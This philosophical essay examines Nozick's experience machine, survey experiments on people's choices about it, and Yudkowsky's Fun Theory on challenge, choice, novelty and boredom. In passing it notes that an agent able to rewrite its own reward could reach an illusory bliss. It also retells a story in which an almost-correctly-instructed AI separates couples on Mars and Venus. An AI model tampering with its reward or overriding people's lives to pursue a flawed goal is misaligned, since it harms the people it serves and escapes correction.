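The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces a later, 1989 version of the thought experiment that closes several loopholes. You enter for the rest of your life and forget having entered, whereas in the 1974 version people came out every two years. The machine can include some uncertainty if you like surprises. Friendly aliens run it and everyone else may enter too, so you needn't stay out to look after other people.

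Nozick's experience machine is a test for any theory that says only how a life feels from the inside can make it go well or badly for the person living it. The most famous such theory is hedonism about well-being, which counts only pleasure and pain. These theories seem to imply that you should enter the machine. Most readers of the original story say they wouldn't, and Nozick's supporters infer that contact with reality matters in itself.

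A survey can't prove that people ought to want what they want, and the article treats the step from one to the other as an inference to the best explanation. The gap between what people want and what is good for them is narrower if fun depends on human evaluators. On David Lewis's theory, for example, a thing is a value if we would value it after imagining it as fully as we can, so careful answers about the machine are fairly direct evidence of what is valuable. But they are evidence only if they reflect what people value rather than some distraction in the story.

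Yudkowsky's version leaves out the choice and describes the result. He imagines a mind with almost the whole specification of the feelings that humans most enjoy, but without the idea that those feelings should be about something real. The mind feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. An agent that can rewrite its own reward might reach the same condition by another route. Yudkowsky calls this future boring and repetitive, even though the mind constantly feels that it is meeting something incredibly new. This is harder to accept than his verdict on the nonsentient optimizer, because this mind has experiences and greatly enjoys them.

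Two friends who enter a shared simulation would be wrong about their surroundings but would still have each other, whereas the mind in Yudkowsky's example has only the feeling of having a friend.

### What people choose when researchers ask them

In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's story. He asked participants to imagine learning that, because of a mistake, they had already spent their whole lives in a machine, and then asked whether they wanted to unplug.

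De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates, in three groups of 24, whether they would unplug from an experience machine. One group was told nothing about their real lives, another that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and the third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Only three students in the prison group (13 per cent) wanted to unplug, compared with about half of each other group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13 per cent, which makes the effect look larger than it was. The Monaco result is more interesting, because half of that group turned down a life that was both real and luxurious.

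De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. People may refuse to enter or leave the machine because they don't want to abandon the life they know.

Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it, in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). When he gave marketing and philosophy students Nozick's 1974 story, 84 per cent chose reality. But about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that Nozick had told readers to ignore, such as worries that it might malfunction. Another 9 per cent said, in effect, that coming out every two years would be depressing, a complaint a hedonist could make.

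Weijers then rewrote the story so that participants decided what would be best for a stranger who had spent half her life in a machine and had most of her enjoyable experiences there. Only 45 per cent chose reality for her. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), a set of slides from a later workshop, attributes 16 points of the drop of about 40 percentage points to removing irrelevant features of the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to neutralising the status quo. By his figures, status quo bias explains less than a third of the change.

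Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 71 per cent of their participants refused a short version of the machine, but only 47 per cent refused a pill that produced the pleasure instead. A pill is more familiar than a tank. It also lets people stay in touch with the world, because it changes how they feel but not what they perceive. The drop is roughly what we would expect if some people refuse the machine because they value that contact. Nearly half the participants still refused the pill, even though it involved no illusion, perhaps because they want their feelings to fit what is actually happening to them.

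Some philosophers have hoped that expert judgement would be steadier. Löhr (2018) tested this in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* by giving philosophers several versions of the story. They were only slightly more consistent than laypeople. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople ignored parts of the story or added things to it.

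Weijers's 2018 workshop slides also report two new surveys of online workers in the United States, which had not been peer reviewed. He asked 140 people whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine where life would be vastly more enjoyable and varied, and 58 per cent said no. He told another 101 people that their family, friends and dependants had all entered machines of their own. Respondents would lose contact with these people either way, but would meet enhanced imitations of them inside the machine. This time only 32 per cent said no.

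### What status quo bias leaves over

Weijers and Nicholls (2018) argue in *Freebie Problem* that the experiments undercut two claims in Nozick's argument. In the cleaner scenarios, the majority who prefer reality is small or absent, which counts against the claim that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer it once they set aside their duties to others. People's answers also change with the status quo, which shouldn't matter if they were simply weighing reality against pleasure. This counts against the claim that the best explanation for the preference is that reality matters to them in itself.

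Both criticisms seem fair, and the figure of 84 per cent clearly isn't a pure measure of how much people value reality.

But if status quo bias explains why people refuse to enter the machine in Nozick's story, it also explains why some students stayed connected in De Brigard's, so their choice doesn't give hedonists much support either.

The bias also can't explain why some students chose to leave. About half of those who heard nothing about their real lives were willing to give up everything they had known for a life they couldn't picture. The obvious explanation is that an interest in living in the real world outweighed their attachment to the familiar, though curiosity may have played a part.

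Some of what looks like bias may also be loyalty. A man who won't leave his wife for someone more entertaining isn't misjudging probabilities or clinging irrationally to the status quo. Following an earlier critic, Basil Smith, Weijers suggests that most or all of the apparent bias may come from a wish to keep existing relationships. Weijers's two surveys fit this idea well. He concludes that reality isn't all that good without family, but wanting one's actual sister rather than a perfect imitation is a way of caring about something beyond one's own experience.

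In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) remains unconvinced that reality is what people care about. The paper adds risk aversion to the list of distorting factors and cites users of the virtual world Second Life, who find meaning in simulated experiences. That example is weaker than it looks, because the other people in Second Life are real.

Several philosophers have tried to avoid these problems by comparing two lives that feel the same. Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, and a second man who has identical experiences but whose family and colleagues are all pretending for their own gain. Most people think the first life is better, and neither man has to leave anything behind. When Rowland (2017) asked which of two equally pleasant lives a stranger should choose, more than 90 per cent of participants picked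 the one in touch with reality. But Rowland didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say.

### The hedonist's reply

Hedonists answer these comparisons with what is known as the freebie problem. When two lives contain the same pleasure, a hedonist loses nothing by choosing the real one, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that hedonism is true. A real life is worth 100 to them on either view, and an identical life in the machine is worth 100 if hedonism is true and 50 if it is false. The machine life has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95, so they should choose the real one. The choice is therefore weak evidence about whether hedonism is true. However, the freebie problem doesn't explain away the feeling that the deceived businessman's life is worse, because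 that feeling is a judgement about the lives themselves rather than a choice made under uncertainty about hedonism.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that moral considerations distort our judgement. Someone who really makes scientific discoveries helps other people, unlike someone who only seems to make them, so we may admire the first life more even if it is no better for the person who lives it. This explanation is plausible for discoveries but works less well for the businessman, because the two versions of his life differ mainly in what other people give him. The deceivers' bad behaviour may still affect our judgement in his case.

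Matthew Silverstein offers a more ambitious reply, arguing that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a modest version of this is credible. The thought of climbing into the machine is unpleasant, and people often give up a larger benefit to avoid something briefly unpleasant, as when they put off going to the dentist. But even if we came to want friends because they gave us pleasure, it doesn't follow that the pleasure is what we now want.

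In *Intrinsic Value*, Moore compares a drunkard who takes intense pleasure in breaking crockery with a man who fully appreciates *King Lear*. If their pleasure is equal, a hedonist must say that their states of mind are equally worth having. Moore thought that hardly anyone who saw this clearly could believe it, but he conceded that he could not prove wrong anyone who did. He himself thought that every intrinsic good seems to be a complex whole with a considerable variety of parts, so pleasure alone, however intense, could never be good.

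### People who value the experience itself

Some readers of Fun Theory complain that Yudkowsky writes as if people could want science or games for their own sake, but never the feelings they produce. One of these readers once planned to have a friendly AI remove their capacity for boredom, because that seemed easier than rearranging the universe to keep them entertained. A couple of years later, the same reader wrote that being useful and having real relationships were essential to enjoying life.

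The complaint is partly right. *Value is Fragile* includes enjoyable experiences among the things worth wanting, and the nonsentient optimizer is a warning about what happens without them. So Yudkowsky accepts that people value experience for its own sake, but he says much less about people for whom experience would be enough.

The number of such people is hard to estimate. In the first of the 2018 surveys, 42 per cent accepted the machine, but it offered them a far more enjoyable life without illness or disability, so someone could care a great deal about reality and still accept. Participants who had felt depressed during the past week were also more likely to accept, which suggests that some were weighing the machine against an unhappy life. Weijers warns that he tested many variables without correcting for their number, so this result is tentative.

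If some people would still choose the machine after full reflection, then Lewis's "we" splits into two groups. The machine could provide everything that one group means by a life worth living while leaving out something essential to the other. A utility function that counted only feelings would give those who refuse the machine a future they would reject if they understood it, and one that gave no weight to experiences without real objects would do the same to those who choose it.

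## What Fun Theory says a life with fun contains

Someone who turns down the experience machine still has to say what they want instead. Yudkowsky answers in a sequence of more than twenty posts, which he summarizes in *31 Laws of Fun*. The summary begins by advising anyone inventing a utopia to test it by picturing a typical day for someone who has lived there for some time, rather than the moment of first hearing the good news. A tired, poor peasant would be delighted to learn that nobody works in heaven and that the streets are gold, but might be less delighted after two months there.

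The rule also counts against futures that seem mainly reassuring. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky admits that his own serious proposals used to be safe and sober, with everything voluntary and the exits clearly marked. He came to suspect these would appeal mostly to people in constant danger of death or injury, and less to people who felt safe. So he tried to invent a better world in which he would feel out of place, much as our world would amaze, disgust and frighten Benjamin Franklin. Its people had got rid of science textbooks and thought it rude to discuss science in public, because that spoiled the discoveries for others. Yudkowsky had always loved the idea of science as public knowledge, but this alternative partly persuaded him. He doesn't treat shock as evidence of improvement, since very few uncomfortable changes are improvements.

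*Varieties of Doom*, a 2025 forum post, applies the point about peasants to Yudkowsky's own readers. Peasants pictured heaven as rest because they never stopped working, and the dreams of LessWrong's readers may likewise reflect how hurried they are.

The rule assumes that people get used to good fortune, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. The classic evidence is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, a small 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman that compared 22 lottery winners with 22 other people and 29 paralysed accident victims. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the comparison group at 3.82, a difference that could be due to chance. The accident victims rated theirs at 2.96, so even this study doesn't suggest that people adapt to everything.

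*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, used much better data, from a survey of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Large prizes had raised life satisfaction, and the gain showed no sign of fading, though the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Complete adaptation to money looks doubtful, then. This doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's test, which depends only on the weaker claim that a first reaction may differ from the everyday one.

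Yudkowsky also wants each person's life to keep getting better, through improvements that come as pleasant surprises. Alicorn (2012) replies to his summary law by law in *Local Ordinances of Fun*. Her only response to the law about surprises is a long scream. She also asks why a life that is already wonderful should have to improve, and argues that if it starts to feel flat, it hasn't stayed wonderful.

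### Challenge in place of ease

*High Challenge* starts from the prophecy that machines will one day do all the work and people will play computer games to avoid boredom. But games contain difficult tasks, so programs will help players who get stuck. Making the games easier would be simpler still, since players want gold and experience points and would get them faster. If this reasoning is followed to its end, everyone stares forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN".

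People don't play games for the gold. Yudkowsky thinks the ideal should be to get rid of low-quality work to make room for better work, rather than to get rid of work altogether. He makes an exception for goals where only the result matters. Someone who has enjoyed searching for a cure for cancer for twenty years should still buy one from an alien for thirty dollars, because one patient's suffering outweighs the searcher's fun. But once cancer is gone, curing it can't give anyone's life a purpose, so Yudkowsky thinks that in the long run people need activities that are good to pursue as well as good to complete.

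Yudkowsky says that we should value "4D states, rather than 3D states", meaning stretches of history and not snapshots. If a utility function scores only the final state, earlier events affect its score only through the traces they leave. One reader objected that an agent that looked only at the end would lose nothing, because memories are part of the final snapshot. But a runner with false memories of a race could end up in exactly the same state as one who ran it, and Yudkowsky wants the rivals to be real, the runner to have a real chance of losing, and the effort to be the runner's own.

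The nearest psychological research concerns flow, the state of being so absorbed in an activity that you notice little else. The traditional theory holds that flow arises when a task's difficulty matches a person's skill. Carlton Fong, Diana Zaleski and Jennifer Leach (2015) pooled 28 studies in *The Challenge–Skill Balance and Antecedents of Flow* and found a moderate relationship between that match and flow. This supports Yudkowsky's dislike of ease, but it doesn't show that harder tasks are better regardless of skill, and other factors could also contribute substantially to flow.

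Players give different accounts of what makes a game fun. Scientific American describes games such as *Super Meat Boy*, which admirers praise for being brutally difficult. One reader of *High Challenge* says a game is only significantly fun if he fails repeatedly before getting good at it. Another had played *World of Warcraft* for just over 1,000 hours and attributed much of its appeal to clear goals and a steady trickle of rewards, which he compared to wireheading, or stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly. By contrast, *Fun Theory in EverQuest* suggests that *World of Warcraft*'s designers removed the work and lost something valuable with it.

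### Bodies, tools and skill

Yudkowsky thinks a good life should fully occupy the senses and the body as well as the brain. He says that either the world should be more like the ancestral savanna than a windowless office, or people should have new bodies and brains that suit other complicated environments. Alicorn replied that evolution fitted her ancestors to survive on the savanna, not to thrive there, and that offices have air conditioning. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had only said *more* like a savanna than an office, so a forest on a summer's day would also qualify.

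A related law is that people should live by their own strength. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows, whittled their own flutes and played their own music. In imagined futures, people often get more and more buttons that do things they understand less and less. Yudkowsky would rather ask what interesting things the inhabitants could do with their own minds and bodies, or with tools they know how to build.

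Alicorn wonders what would happen if she wanted to play the flute now but wasn't due to learn to whittle one until her seventeenth century. She doesn't want to eat bugs for fifty years while she works out how to fire pottery for cooking. She also disputes the history, arguing that people in hunter-gatherer bands ate food others had caught and listened to music others played, and that specialising and giving gifts are as old as making one's own tools.

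Her objection seems right against a rule that everyone must make everything, but it is weaker against the worry behind the rule. A friend told Alicorn that the biggest negative factor in her own life, and in the lives of many people she knew, was knowing that they weren't good at much. Someone who buys a flute can still become good at playing it, unlike someone who presses a button marked "music". One commenter suggested giving the flute-player an instrument at the start and letting all later rewards come from playing it.

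### Help that leaves a person in control

Parents can give their children so much help that the children never become strong. Yudkowsky's example in *Free to Optimize* is a child with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, who still has plenty to do but little need to do it. With help from a much more intelligent being, a person's choices could even stop affecting what happens to that person.

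Suppose a powerful AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250. Although you appear to have made 99.975 per cent of the money, the AI would have given you the whole million if it had predicted that you would do nothing. A second AI gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do and leaves you to earn what you can on top of that.

| The AI's policy | You do nothing | You work | Difference your work makes |
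|---|---|---|---|
| Top you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give $1,000,000 regardless | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $999,750 |

The second AI gives away 4,000 times as much money but controls your life less. Yudkowsky argues that you can control your life even if physics is deterministic, because your decisions are part of the physics. You lose that control only when something else looks over the alternatives first and picks the result.

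But if the second AI chose its gift because it wanted you to end up with exactly $1,999,750, then it is steering you, even though it hands over the same sum. Yudkowsky accepts that people may therefore care how a helper reached its decision as well as what it did. A reader proposed a simpler test, checking whether working more or less would have changed the result proportionately. That test seems to give the right answer in all three cases without anyone having to inspect the AI's reasoning.

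Some recent research on flow fits this argument better than it fits the older idea about difficulty. In *A Computational Theory of the Subjective Experience of Flow* (2022), David Melnikoff, Ryan Carlson and Paul Stillman proposed that people become absorbed when their actions carry a lot of information about whether they will reach their goal, and five experiments supported the idea. If an AI always tops you up to a million, your actions carry no information about whether you will get there. However, the experiments measured absorption in short tasks. A convincing illusion of control might produce the same feeling, but Yudkowsky wants to actually steer his life.

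His tentative solution comes from the law. The standard reason for judges to follow precedent is that people can plan their lives if they know how courts will rule. A benevolent power might similarly give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to understand, and then stop intervening. People know that gravity has no exceptions, so they learn how it works and build aeroplanes accordingly instead of praying to be spared.

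### Options that do harm

An ideally rational agent can't lose by gaining an option it knows to be worse, because it can ignore that option. *Harmful Options* gives several reasons why people can lose this way. Someone who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen passes up thirteen others, compared with one on a menu of two. Losses hurt more than equal gains please (Yudkowsky puts the factor at 2 to 2.5), so the longer menu may leave the diner less happy.

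One reader attributed the trouble with long menus to how much you have to know about your own preferences. Choosing consistently among 2^N options takes at least N bits of information about them, so a menu of 64 dishes takes at least 6 bits. Most people don't know their own tastes that precisely. If you wait for four companions to order and then copy one of them, you need only 2 bits.

The evidence for this part of Fun Theory has weakened most since Yudkowsky wrote. In the best-known experiment, from *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set out either 6 or 24 jams in a grocery shop. About 30 per cent of those who stopped at the small display bought a jar, compared with 3 per cent at the large one. But in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010), Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants in total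 and found that the average effect of having more options was almost zero. In November 2009, a reader of *Harmful Options* had already linked to a report that the effect wasn't robust.

Results vary a good deal around the average. In *Choice Overload* (2015), Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman looked at 99 results from 7,202 participants and found that large sets of options cause trouble under some conditions, such as when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they like. So the dessert example may be true of an indecisive diner with an unfamiliar menu, but it isn't true of people in general.

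The factor of 2 to 2.5 for losses has held up better. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), by Alexander Brown, Taisuke Imai and colleagues, gives an average of about 1.96 across 607 estimates.

Yudkowsky also cited, from memory, an experiment in which people who resisted a cookie did worse on later mental tests. He was probably thinking of a 1998 study by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, *Ego Depletion*. Participants who had to eat radishes and leave the chocolates and cookies alone gave up on unsolvable puzzles after about 8 minutes, while those who ate the sweets lasted about 19. Large attempts to reproduce the general effect have mostly failed. Martin Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories and found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Resisting temptation may still be unpleasant, but the claim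 that it uses up mental energy is now hard to defend.

Yudkowsky's most interesting argument is a thought experiment that doesn't depend on any of these studies. He imagines a computer game with an always-visible corridor that bypasses every enemy and supplies all the same rewards. He argues that even a player who never took it would enjoy the game less for knowing it was there. Readers reported something similar in real games. One plays *Skyrim* at high difficulty and feels tempted to lower it after every hard battle. These reports are anecdotal, but the effect is familiar to anyone who has done a crossword with the answers on the next page.

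*Devil's Offers* considers options that are both easy and dangerous, such as an addictive drug or a permanent escape into virtual reality. As MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers* summarises the problem, a single failure of resolve in a lifetime could be permanent. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving in each day. Their chance of holding out for a century is 0.9999^36,500, or about 2.6 per cent.

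*Devil's Offers* takes its setting from John C. Wright's Golden Oecumene novels. One reader complained that Yudkowsky had forgotten a safeguard in the novels, where characters can sign a contract authorising someone else to keep them from addictions by force. Another replied that the characters can also cancel the contract. Whether such contracts work presumably depends on how long cancelling takes, since a month's delay would outlast most moments of weakness.

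Yudkowsky distinguishes powers that people grow into from powers that someone hands them too early, and he doesn't conclude that a benevolent ruler should ban everything dangerous. He hopes that a person who gradually became intelligent enough to edit their own mind would also understand what might go wrong. Stopping that person could be too much interference. He has no settled answer on who should decide when to remove a choice.

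### Superior beings and large crowds

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky objects to Aslan in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books and the machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels because they make the human characters unimportant, even though they are on the heroes' side. The Culture is so productive that it has no use for money, and its citizens can have nearly anything they want, but they live among machines far more capable than they are. Yudkowsky sees two remedies, either changing people so that they don't mind being unnecessary or keeping superior beings from interfering in people's lives. He prefers the second, and thinks a powerful AI doesn't have to be sentient or meddle.

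A reader of *High Challenge* drew a different moral from Banks's Culture novels, in which one character waits on tables in a café. Machines could do the job, but he enjoys serving people. Being unnecessary doesn't seem to trouble him, perhaps because his customers still value being served by a person.

Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* raises a harder version of the problem. According to *David Udell's Shortform*, the book imagines machines that are better than people at leisure as well as work. If a benevolent machine could painlessly put a subject into your head, studying it from books would be a kind of masochism. Hiding the machine might not be enough. Alicorn says she would resent an AI that could get her out of a difficulty but wouldn't, just as she resented busywork at school.

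How serious this is depends on what people want from the activity. People run marathons even when they could take a bus to the finish line, because they aren't running to get somewhere. A student who wants to have worked chemistry out herself has a similar reason to refuse the machine, but one who wants only to know it does not. The first student may still need some resolve to keep her reason in mind every evening for a thousand years.

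"Dunbar's Function" applies the same worry to other human beings. Our ancestors lived in bands of about fifty, where a person might well be the best at something and could argue with whoever was in charge. People today compete with billions of others, see exceptionally rich and beautiful people in the media every day, and almost never know their president. Yudkowsky thinks people would be happier if they compared themselves with fewer others. A local choir or chess club partly provides this, though its members can still compare themselves with the world champions they watch on their phones.

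### Other people

Yudkowsky warns against making life easier by reducing people's need for one another. Other minds are among the most complicated things anyone deals with, and people deal with them partly through sympathy, not just by working out how to influence them. An artificially perfect romantic partner would take much of this away.

His short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" shows what he has in mind. An AI with almost the right instructions sends the men to Mars and the women to Venus, and gives each of them a newly made partner designed to suit them. This separates husbands from wives, so people lose the particular person they loved, along with the need to adapt to anyone who wasn't made for them. By a measure that counted only satisfaction with one's partner, everybody might still be better off. The new partners needn't be illusions, so the complaint against the experience machine doesn't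 apply in its simple form.

Some readers thought this sounded like a great utopia. In the thread *[SEQ RERUN] Failed Utopia 4-2*, one reader found the story's treatment of women offensive and noticed that its hero never mentions coworkers or board-game rivals. Another replied that Yudkowsky was depicting one of countless ways to get an AI almost right, and that the AI's opinions shouldn't be mistaken for his. That is a fair defence of the author, but the complaint about friends is still a good Fun Theory objection to the AI's world, since most people would now have half their friends and relatives on another planet.

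Yudkowsky thinks that men's characteristics and women's desires are badly matched on average, and he suggests nudging both until the problem is solvable but not trivial. Alicorn finds this alarming and inconsistent with his own advice, discussed in "Changing Emotions", to change the environment before changing minds. In three minutes she thought of several gentler measures, including perfect birth control, better health and complete privacy.

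### Pain and stakes

An unskilled torturer can cause more pain in thirty seconds than the most skilled lover can cause pleasure in thirty minutes. Yudkowsky considers two ways to correct this imbalance. One would keep some pain but make it proportionate, so that touching a hot stove gives you a blister but glancing away for two seconds can't put you in a wheelchair for life. The other would abolish pain entirely. He says stories can't do without it, but leaves open whether the real world should.

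He is right to leave the question open. Readers lose interest unless characters suffer, but that doesn't mean the characters would be worse off without the suffering. A commenter called taw, replying to Alicorn, observed that countries in good fiction settle their differences by a world war, while in a good reality they do it through months of tedious trade negotiations.

But stakes needn't involve much pain. Yudkowsky also objects to a life of one excellent video game after another, with no lasting consequences. A reader replied that people can discuss their games, learn from them and play them together, so some consequences do last. In a good future, people looking for a cause would find few victims to rescue, but they would still have friends, shared projects and the truth to care about. Yudkowsky thinks part of the challenge for any writer is to make a story out of these.

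### Religious accounts of a perfect afterlife

Yudkowsky's other complaint about the Christian heaven, besides the peasant's gold streets, is that it consists of things people think they ought to enjoy. Singing hymns for ever doesn't sound like much fun, but believers can't easily say so, because they are supposed to enjoy worship. He thinks that if even the reward promised by a perfect designer fails the test of an ordinary day, the promise can't do much to justify the suffering before it. A reader who had spent two years at a Bible college objected that the last chapters of Revelation, which describe the golden city, are largely symbolic and never mention endless hymns. A believer could also reply that souls in heaven will have changed to love what they do there. That reply makes heaven resemble the world of the contented digit-copiers, and whether it succeeds depends on whether one reads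 "fun" flexibly or rigidly.

### One author's tastes

Alicorn objects more generally that Yudkowsky assumes people are more alike than they are. He worries about spoiling the pleasure of discovering a fact, but she often just wants someone to tell her. She also likes comfort, whereas he wants a future that would shock him. She says she has never yet overestimated how much people differ, and she doubts that anyone could write a list that would suit everyone.

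Taw adds that literary utopias leave out what people choose when they can choose almost anything. He says nobody in them watches kitten videos, though people in a real utopia would probably want to watch hundreds of hours of them. Others disputed his picture of what the internet reveals about people's tastes. Even so, very little on Yudkowsky's list is restful or silly.

Yudkowsky admits that the list is incomplete. Near the end of *31 Laws of Fun*, he says he didn't happen to write about humour, but a world without laughter would be sad. He also leaves satisfying all the laws at once as an exercise for the reader. This may be impossible, since a law against leaving people to face dangerous temptations will sometimes conflict with a law against managing their lives.

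The gaps would be disastrous if someone gave the list to a powerful AI as a set of rules. Alicorn fears a similar outcome, in which people who wanted a forbidden thing would know that somebody had believed in a law of fun and programmed a machine to enforce it. Vladimir Nesov replies that this misunderstands the purpose of the sequence, which is to train readers to notice what is wrong with a proposed utopia. He thinks the difficulty of writing a good list is a reason not to put one into an AI, and that the builders should instead give the AI a way to work out what the rules ought to be.

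## Novelty, boredom and whether fun could run out

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a man called Peer lives as a computer program and has all the time he could want. He has written over 300 comic operas, proved new results in group theory and spent 67 years studying the brain. Now he makes table legs. His warehouse holds 162,329 of them, and he can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

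Peer isn't bored, because software called his exoself gives him a new passion at random intervals. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky says he loves the novel but finds this passage horrifying. If everything better than table legs eventually runs out, the good life that Fun Theory describes can't last. He had worried about this for years, asking in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) whether eternal life would be boring and whether people would ever run out of fun.

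One reader pointed out that Peer may not have run out of better things to do, since his exoself picks at random and happened to pick table legs. So the scene shows only that a mind could be content with table legs. Whether it would ever have to settle for them depends on how much there is to do and what counts as new.

### What counts as new

Yudkowsky counts an activity as new if it teaches you an insight you didn't have before. Someone solving their first Rubik's Cube can discover the idea of an operator, a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. They can also discover parity, which explains why some arrangements are impossible to reach. A second scrambled cube, or a larger one with four squares to an edge, may still be difficult, but it teaches much less. Learning is fun, but each insight makes many later problems easier and so leaves less fun in them.

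A new fact isn't enough to make an experience fun. You may never have known that 845 × 109 = 92,105, but you probably won't enjoy learning it much. A new appearance isn't enough either. If someone plays the same level of *Super Mario Brothers* for ever and the pixels change colour slightly each time, Yudkowsky says they are still doing the same thing over and over.

Some readers defended woodwork. One knew a mathematics professor who had made many bows and still enjoyed it. Another argued that a craftsman pursuing perfection would always find some flaw to correct, and a third imagined that the 89,402nd piece of wood might have something crawling in it that upset Peer's whole theory of table legs. The second and third readers accept Yudkowsky's standard, because they defend the work by finding something in it to learn. The bow-maker may be an exception, if he simply likes making bows.

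Breathing is a harder case, since it teaches nothing and yet nobody wants to be bored with it. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky exempts two kinds of repetition from boredom. The first is very low-level processes, such as breathing and cell division, which we can't avoid repeating and which support everything else. The second is very high-level activities that we value or identify with, such as thinking and learning from evidence. A physicist who got bored with updating her beliefs from observations, and started believing whatever she read on the internet forum 4chan, would not have found a new source of fun. Yudkowsky thinks people should seek novelty between these two levels.

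Yudkowsky's example of the upper level is a conscious chess computer. It meets new opponents and invents new strategies, and every game seems different. Then it gains the ability to watch its own program running, and sees the same code evaluate positions, sort the possible moves and pick the best one every time. Yudkowsky has a "small unreasonable fear" that if he understood intelligence completely, every new problem would feel like one more case of being intelligent. He doesn't expect this to happen, because he already knows roughly how learning works and still enjoys it, and because a mind that could edit itself might reasonably choose not to be bored by its own basic workings.

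The chess computer hasn't started doing anything different, so whether its behavior is repetitive depends on the level at which someone describes it. This is a weakness in the theory, because "the middle" has no precise boundaries. Some readers proposed a simpler rule, that we don't get bored with anything that serves a further goal. Players don't mind pressing the jump button thousands of times in *Super Mario Brothers*, because jumping moves Mario through the level. But filling in tax returns also serves a goal, and most people find it very boring. The rule explains why people tolerate repetition better than it explains why some repetition isn't dull.

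### Boredom in a utility function

A crude form of boredom is fairly easy to write into a utility function. Suppose an agent has four turns and can spend each one on activity A, worth 10, or activity B, worth 9. Each immediate repeat halves the activity's value, and switching to the other activity restores it.

| Sequence | Values with boredom | Total with boredom | Total with fixed values |
|---|---|---|---|
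| AAAA | 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 | 18.75 | 40 |
| ABAB | 10 + 9 + 10 + 9 | 38 | 38 |

The agent with boredom prefers ABAB, while one that simply adds up fixed values prefers AAAA and would go on preferring A for ever.

*Varieties of Doom* claims that classic von Neumann–Morgenstern utility can't represent boredom. This kind of utility comes from a theorem about preferences among lotteries, meaning gambles over outcomes, that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Suppose an agent can rank any two lotteries, never ranks them in a circle, treats no outcome as infinitely better than another, and doesn't reverse a preference when the same third lottery is mixed into both options. Then each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

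The theorem doesn't restrict what counts as an outcome. If the outcomes are whole histories, AAAA can have a utility of 18.75 and ABAB a utility of 38, and an even chance of each has an expected utility of 28.375. The agent then dislikes repetition and still satisfies all the theorem's conditions.

The claim is correct if the value of a history must be the sum of fixed values for each moment. Someone who dislikes repetition prefers A followed by B (AB) to A twice (AA), and also prefers BA to BB. AB and AA differ only in the second moment, so the first preference requires B to be worth more than A in that moment. The second preference requires A to be worth more than B in the same moment, so no fixed values can satisfy both. A sum can represent these preferences if the description of each moment includes what came before it, so that "A straight after A" counts as different from "A straight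 after B".

The post gives the example of a person who misses summer in winter and winter in summer. This person might pay a pound to swap summer for winter and later another pound to swap back. For their money they have had a summer and a winter, which is what they wanted. The trades only resemble a money pump, in which an agent with truly circular preferences pays for a series of trades that returns it to where it started, and gets nothing for its money.

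If outcomes are described so finely that any difference in history can count as a difference in outcome, almost any behaviour can be made to look consistent, and the theory rules out very little. Listing the utilities one by one also becomes impossible, since a choice of ten activities on each of a hundred turns gives 10^100 histories. *Varieties of Doom* suggests that boredom in a working mind is more like a general mechanism that responds to slow learning or breaks repetitive loops than like an entry in a table of values. That seems right as a description of how one would build such a mind, even though the mathematical claim is too strong.

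The halving rule is still a poor model of human boredom. An agent following it could alternate between the same two activities forever without getting bored. And unless someone also specifies when two activities count as the same, changing the colour of one pixel could restore an activity's full value.

### Williams and the woman who lived too long

The best-known argument that fun must run out comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. His 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case" takes its title from Karel Čapek's play about Elina Makropulos, who drinks an elixir and stays the same age for 300 years. By then she finds life dull and empty, so she refuses another dose and dies.

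Williams distinguishes two kinds of desire. People want water and oxygen only on the condition that they are going to stay alive, so he calls such desires conditional. Categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a novel or see one's children grow up, give a person a reason to stay alive in the first place. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct his argument in three steps:

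1. Given enough time, a person will satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire she has.
2. She will then either become unbearably bored or develop completely new desires.
3. In neither case does she now have a reason to want to live that long.

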